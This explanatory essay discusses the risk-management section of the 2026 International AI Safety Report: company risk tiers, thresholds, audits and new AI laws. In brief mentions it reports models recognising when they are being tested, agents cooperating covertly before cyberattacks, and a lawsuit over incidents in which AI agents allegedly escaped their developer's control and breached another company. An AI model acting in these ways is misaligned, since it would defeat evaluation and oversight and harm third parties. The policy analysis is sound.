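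| Analysis and evaluation | 14 | Delphi studies; probabilistic risk assessment; risk thresholds; safety cases |
| Mitigation | 9 | Defence in depth; vetting of users; if-then commitments, which tie set safeguards to set test results |
| Governance | 7 | Incident reporting; risk registers; protection for whistleblowers |

The 2026 report has fewer stages than before because it merges assessment (how big is the risk?) with evaluation (is it tolerable?). This is tidier, but the old headings made it easier to notice when a company had answered the first question and skipped the second. Other changes are improvements. Safety cases have moved from mitigation to analysis and evaluation, which fits better because they are arguments that a system is safe and don't themselves reduce risk. Delphi studies now come under analysis and evaluation too, which suits Murray's use of them to quantify risks.

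Forecasting now has its own entry. It is useful for risks with little history, because forecasters can give the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, and others can check their record afterwards. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, about ten should happen. This check is little use for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a track record. Bengio's foreword credits the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute with research behind the edition's own scenarios and forecasts.

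Probabilistic risk assessment helps identify which step in a chain of events contributes most to the danger. In January 2025 the writers said that using it as the nuclear industry does was not yet typical for AI. According to the 2026 entry, researchers have adapted the method for advanced AI, but the only paper cited is by Wisakanto and colleagues. That paper is evidence that someone has worked out how to apply the method to AI, but little evidence that companies use it. Another difficulty, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that a language model can fail in ways that hide the error.

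The four tables list 37 methods in alphabetical order, which doesn't tell a company where to start. Bengio and colleagues call the lists illustrative, warn that some methods won't suit every developer, and report that evidence on how well any of them works in practice is still limited. Ranking the methods would therefore have been mostly guesswork.

The chapter also describes weaknesses in the most common evaluation methods. Many models now score near the top of older benchmarks, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Red-teaming results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they try.

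### Four companies' risk tiers

The longest table in section 3.2 compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously. Their tiers have similar names but work quite differently.

| Company | Risks covered | Tiers and responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: apply safeguards and security controls. Critical: halt further development until both meet a stricter standard |
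| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations, still under assessment | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with stricter deployment and security standards at level 3. Level 4 and above not yet defined |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate: release with suitable protections. High: do not release. Critical: stop development |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | Model risk scores 1 to 5, with more documentation and more senior approval as the score rises |

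Suppose a model could give real help to someone planning a biological attack. OpenAI could rate it High and still release it with safeguards. Meta's framework would rule out releasing a model rated High, though Meta could add protections first to lower the rating. A policymaker who reads only the labels could easily think the two companies had reached the same judgement.

NVIDIA's scale mostly determines who has to approve a model. At level 4, the head of a business unit signs off on a detailed risk assessment. At level 5, an independent committee does, such as the company's AI ethics committee. This makes it clear who is accountable, but the table doesn't give a level at which a model must be rejected. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a different gap, because it hadn't yet defined the levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic replaced that version in the month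 the report came out, so the comparison was partly out of date almost immediately.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al.), also published in February 2026, describes the same split between companies that use thresholds as tripwires and companies that use them as ladders of safeguards. Its 29 authors include Murray, as well as Stephen Casper, Patricia Paskov and Jessica Newman of the report's 2026 writing group. The paper deliberately proposes no specific solutions, and it notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Still, they could criticise company practice more freely than the writers of a government-backed report that makes no recommendations.

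One of their criticisms is that companies often leave no safety margin. A model that tested just under a threshold may really be over it if the tests missed some of its abilities, or if users find better ways to prompt it after release. Engineers allow for this sort of error by setting the working limit below the dangerous one.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The only source they cite for the companies' side of this comparison is a SaferAI assessment by Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, which appears to be an earlier version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the twelve-company study described above. The evidence therefore came from a chapter lead's own organisation, but the report's own table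 supports the finding. None of the table's 12 entries gives a probability of harm. xAI and Magic do use numbers, but these are scores on capability tests.

In US aviation, by contrast, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues add that the regulator sets this limit, whereas AI companies set their own. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can read the framework and the test results, but they have no recognised procedure for confirming or overturning the decision the developer based on them.

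Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model may achieve little if a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If developers accepted any model that raised the existing risk by no more than 10%, and eight releases in a row each raised it by 10%, the risk would reach 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times its original level even though every release met the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also note that companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's.

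Outside checks could catch part of this, but Bengio and colleagues found few that tested whether companies were following their frameworks. They say this is because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little information, and there are no standardised external audits.

Ziosi and colleagues discuss in more detail what makes an audit useful. In many early "external" audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list remedies that other researchers have suggested, such as pooled funding, a regulator that rotates auditors between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Giving auditors enough access is a harder problem. Testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks they might find with access to its internal workings, but a company that grants such access has to worry about theft.

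### The new laws and codes

Few rules had been written for general-purpose AI when the 2025 edition came out. Bengio and colleagues had several to cover in the 2026 edition, though only some are binding.

| Measure | Status | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Documentation and copyright rules; for the most advanced models, also risk assessment, mitigation, security and reports of serious incidents |
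| California's SB 53 | Binding | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| South Korea's framework act on AI | Binding | Requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Categories of risk and countermeasures across development and use |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Voluntary | Public reports on how an organisation manages AI risks |

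By December 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta is not a signatory. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the legal requirements would change practice or reduce harm.

California's SB 53 probably changes the status of company frameworks the most, because a company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, whereas before it risked embarrassment. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and report critical safety incidents to a state agency. New York has a similar law.

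But companies still write their own frameworks. Jackson and colleagues note that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. A developer with vague thresholds could easily comply with both laws, while one with precise thresholds takes on more legal risk. This gives developers a perverse incentive to keep their thresholds vague, at least until regulators set a minimum standard.

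The EU code is more specific. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, explain why they are going ahead with a release, and bring in independent assessors under certain conditions. It still doesn't require numbers. A developer may express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as "moderate" or "critical".

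### Murray's own research and the chapter

Murray's published work is much more quantitative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose representative scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators such as benchmark scores, have experts estimate how those indicators change each part, and combine the estimates by simulation. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker each year × the chance of success × the damage per success. With invented figures, if 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If an AI model raises the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $22.5 million. The actual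 method uses a range for each part, so it gives the probability that damage will exceed a given amount. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks, using estimates from both human experts and language models.

Section 3.2 includes most of these elements but doesn't combine them, and it lists numerical and verbal methods together as options. Murray and colleagues argue for numerical methods because a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, while a forecast of ten times more damage is easy to compare with what happens. They also admit that there is little data to validate such models, and they don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as job losses. These limits seem a good reason for the report's more cautious tone. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, including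 Murray, were still comparing this approach with one based on Bayesian networks, which map how each event changes the probability of the next, and did not conclude that either was better.

Section 3.2 of the report introduces about 170 sources, and Murray co-wrote at least six of them. The writers cite the methodology paper on using risk models to set thresholds, and the framework by Campos and colleagues on several topics. Others of the six or more cover risk tiers, risk governance and outside reviews of company frameworks. For Delphi studies and probabilistic risk assessment, the writers rely on other people's papers, including a guide to the IDEA protocol, the variant of the Delphi method that Murray and colleagues use.

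These citations don't prove that Murray wrote the section. Few people publish on quantifying AI risk, so any competent writer on the subject would have found these papers. The same reasoning would also suggest Ben Bucknall, another chapter lead, who co-wrote a study of company frameworks that section 3.2 cites four times. The February edition appears to be the latest document in the series, so chapter lead is Murray's latest recorded role in the series.

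### Reception and outside assessment since February 2026

Much of the early attention went to the United States, which had supported the first edition but declined to back the second. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* overstates this decision by describing it as walking away from global AI safety. The same article quotes Bengio as saying that the US gave feedback on earlier versions, and the government's reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content or simply wanted less to do with international agreements.

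The US government not endorsing the report probably had little effect on the text. The US isn't listed among the countries with nominees on the advisory panel, but those nominees give only technical feedback. Many of the writers work at American universities and research groups, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the edition. The loss was mainly political, since a shared account of the evidence carries less weight when the country with the most leading developers won't endorse it.

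India, the host of the February summit, was more supportive. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that global risk management frameworks are "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks", which is close to the main finding of section 3.2. The legal blog Inside Privacy presented the edition as evidence for decision-makers. It said more than 100 experts wrote the edition, but that count includes the advisers, who were not authors.

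A few months later, the US government was assessing models before their general release. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. This began to fill the gap that Bengio and colleagues had found, because someone other than the developer now had a say before release. But outsiders can't judge the standard, because the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI and decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

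Courts may become another outside check. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of AI agents, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The case may not be a test of SB 53, since states can also sue companies under older laws. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, while the report focused on decisions made before release.
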